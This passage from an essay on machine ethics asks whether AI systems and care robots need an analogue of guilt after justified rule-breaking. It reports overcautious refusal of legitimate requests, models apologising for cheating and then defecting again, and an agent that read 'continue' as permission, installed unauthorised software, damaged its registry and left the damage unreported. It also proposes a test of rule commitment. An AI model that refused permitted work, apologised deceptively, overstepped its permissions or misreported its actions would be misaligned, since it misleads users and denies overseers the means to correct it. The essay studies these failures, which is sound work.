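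In response to a similar worry, Cogley supposes that military robots will feel no pain and accepts that they may therefore never feel guilt as people do. He wants them to have a state that serves the same function, whether or not it deserves to be called guilt. Such a state is enough for the purposes listed above. For example, a supervisor may want the robot to ask her first next time, and it can do so without feeling bad.

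Replacing compunction with a procedure is less satisfying when somebody has a complaint. The children who missed their picnic may want their father to feel bad about it, and would not be content if he took them out the next day only because a procedure required it. If a machine cannot give people what they want here, a human being may have to. Cogley considers a similar arrangement for robots that commit war crimes. John Danaher had worried that people who cannot satisfactorily punish a robot will look for a scapegoat, perhaps its programmers. One reply is to make commanding officers answerable for any improper harm their robots do. The organisation that runs the care robot could likewise answer for the robot's breaches and apologise to the people affected.

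Many people would prefer this to an apology from the machine, because a machine can express guilt without changing what it does. In Ufeoshi and colleagues' experiments on apologies, the models also gave a reason for apologising. When Claude Opus 4.8 had cheated its partner and said it wanted to repair trust, both players cooperated in the next round about 74 per cent of the time. When Mistral Large 3 gave the same reason in the same situation, both players cooperated about 23 per cent of the time and both defected about 49 per cent. After rounds in which both players had defected, Mistral cooperated about 49 per cent of the time if it had apologised and 94 per cent if it had not.

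So a partner who took Mistral's apologies as a sign of better conduct would often have been wrong. Such mistakes could harm users, since an apology may lead them to check less carefully. Engineers should therefore judge an analogue of compunction by what the system does next, and need not make it express any feeling.

### How high should the bar be?

A system that is too reluctant to break rules will refuse when it should help. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help people get round rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Its test cases include a company policy of shredding financial documents after 90 days when federal law requires keeping them for seven years, and cases in which the rule is good but one person's circumstances obviously justify an exception.

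Suppose the care robot meets 20 situations in which breaking the rule would do 10 units of good, and 1,000 in which it would do 5 units of harm. The robot judges each situation fairly well but not perfectly. A higher bar for breaking the rule makes it miss some of the good breaches but avoid more of the bad ones.

| Policy | Right breaches | Wrong breaches | Good done | Harm done | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
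| Break the rule whenever it seems best | 18 | 20 | +180 | −100 | **+80** |
| Break it only for a clear gain | 14 | 5 | +140 | −25 | **+115** |
| Break it only in extreme cases | 6 | 1 | +60 | −5 | **+55** |
| Never break it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The robot on the first line misjudges only 2 per cent of the situations in which it should keep the rule, yet more than half of its breaches are wrong, because those situations are much more common than the ones in which it should break the rule. Raising the threshold for a breach helps at first, but raising it further does more harm than good. The robot on the third line is safe but leaves 14 patients in pain whom it should have helped.

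The best policy also depends on how much harm a wrong breach does. If each one did 100 units of harm instead of 5, the totals for the first three lines would be −1,820, −360 and −40, and the robot should never break the rule. This is a good argument for allowing no exceptions to a few rules, where a wrong breach would be catastrophic, but not for treating every rule that way.

### Logs, permission and absolute rules

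Simpler arrangements might serve the same purpose as compunction. An absolute rule needs no compunction, because breaking it is never right, but it gives up the good that justified breaches do. Scheutz adds that absolute rules can leave a robot unable to choose. This happens if the robot only checks its actions against a list of forbidden ones and every option, including doing nothing, is forbidden.

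Requiring an AI system to ask a person before breaking a rule makes the rule harder to break and discloses the breach in advance, so it is probably the best arrangement when a suitable person is available. It fails in Scheutz's case because the robot cannot reach anyone. This may be typical, since emergencies and broken connections are among the most likely reasons for departing from a rule. Scheutz thinks a human carer in this position might be willing to ignore strict orders and justify it to the supervisor afterwards.

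The system also has to recognise what counts as permission. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that took the word "continue" as authorisation and began installing software. Twelve minutes later a researcher noticed and told it to stop. The agent halted and explained its mistake. A second agent, assigned to oversight, later found one unauthorised package in a routine review and removed it. But a fuller investigation days later found 107 unauthorised directories and a damaged registry missing 17 of the agent's original skills.

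The agent had readily explained its error but had not given an account of the damage. A log that the agent did not write itself would have been more useful, provided somebody read it. Repair depends on such a record because nobody can correct a change they do not know about.

But a log can have side effects if the system reads it too. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, asked language models to choose for a character such as Alex, who has received €30 by mistake and can return all of it, half or none. The models first read about something good, bad or neutral that the character had done. These deeds had nothing to do with the money, but they systematically changed the models' choices, and the size of the change depended on how good or bad the deeds were. La Cava and Tagarelli point out that AI agents increasingly carry records of their earlier actions.

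A care robot that reads in its own record that it gave medicine without consulting anyone might take this as a precedent. The record should probably include the reason for the breach and the fact that the rule still holds. Whether that would be enough is an empirical question. Keeping an agent committed to a rule after it has rightly broken it is the function of compunction that the other arrangements do least to replace. Requiring permission can make it harder to justify a breach, and a log can ensure disclosure and make repair possible, but neither ensures that the system will keep the rule next time.

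### A test

Researchers could test whether justified exceptions weaken a model's commitment to a rule. They would choose a rule that the model normally keeps, such as consulting a supervisor before giving medicine. In some runs, the model would first face several cases in which it ought to break the rule, and would decide for itself to do so. In others, it would face only ordinary cases. Every run would then continue with the same ordinary cases, in which the supervisor is available and the patient would merely prefer not to wait. If the model kept the rule less often in the runs that began with justified exceptions, the exceptions would have weakened its commitment to the rule.

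The test should end with one more case in which breaking the rule is right, because a model that had become rigid would otherwise seem to pass. The researchers could also record whether the model told the supervisor about its breaches without being asked. They would need to run the test both within a single conversation and after training the model on its own justified exceptions, since the model might keep to the rule in one setting but not the other.

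Nobody seems to have run the whole test, although some studies have run parts of it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested both rules and exceptions, but they presented each scenario separately, so no model met an ordinary case after an exception. La Cava and Tagarelli used a sequence, but the earlier deeds were Alex's and were unrelated to the later choice. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code that users had requested for a good reason, then asked them how to make a quick buck. They did not report whether those models wrote secure code for an ordinary customer. Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models still wrote insecure code, but those models had been trained to write it in every example and had never had to decide when it was justified.
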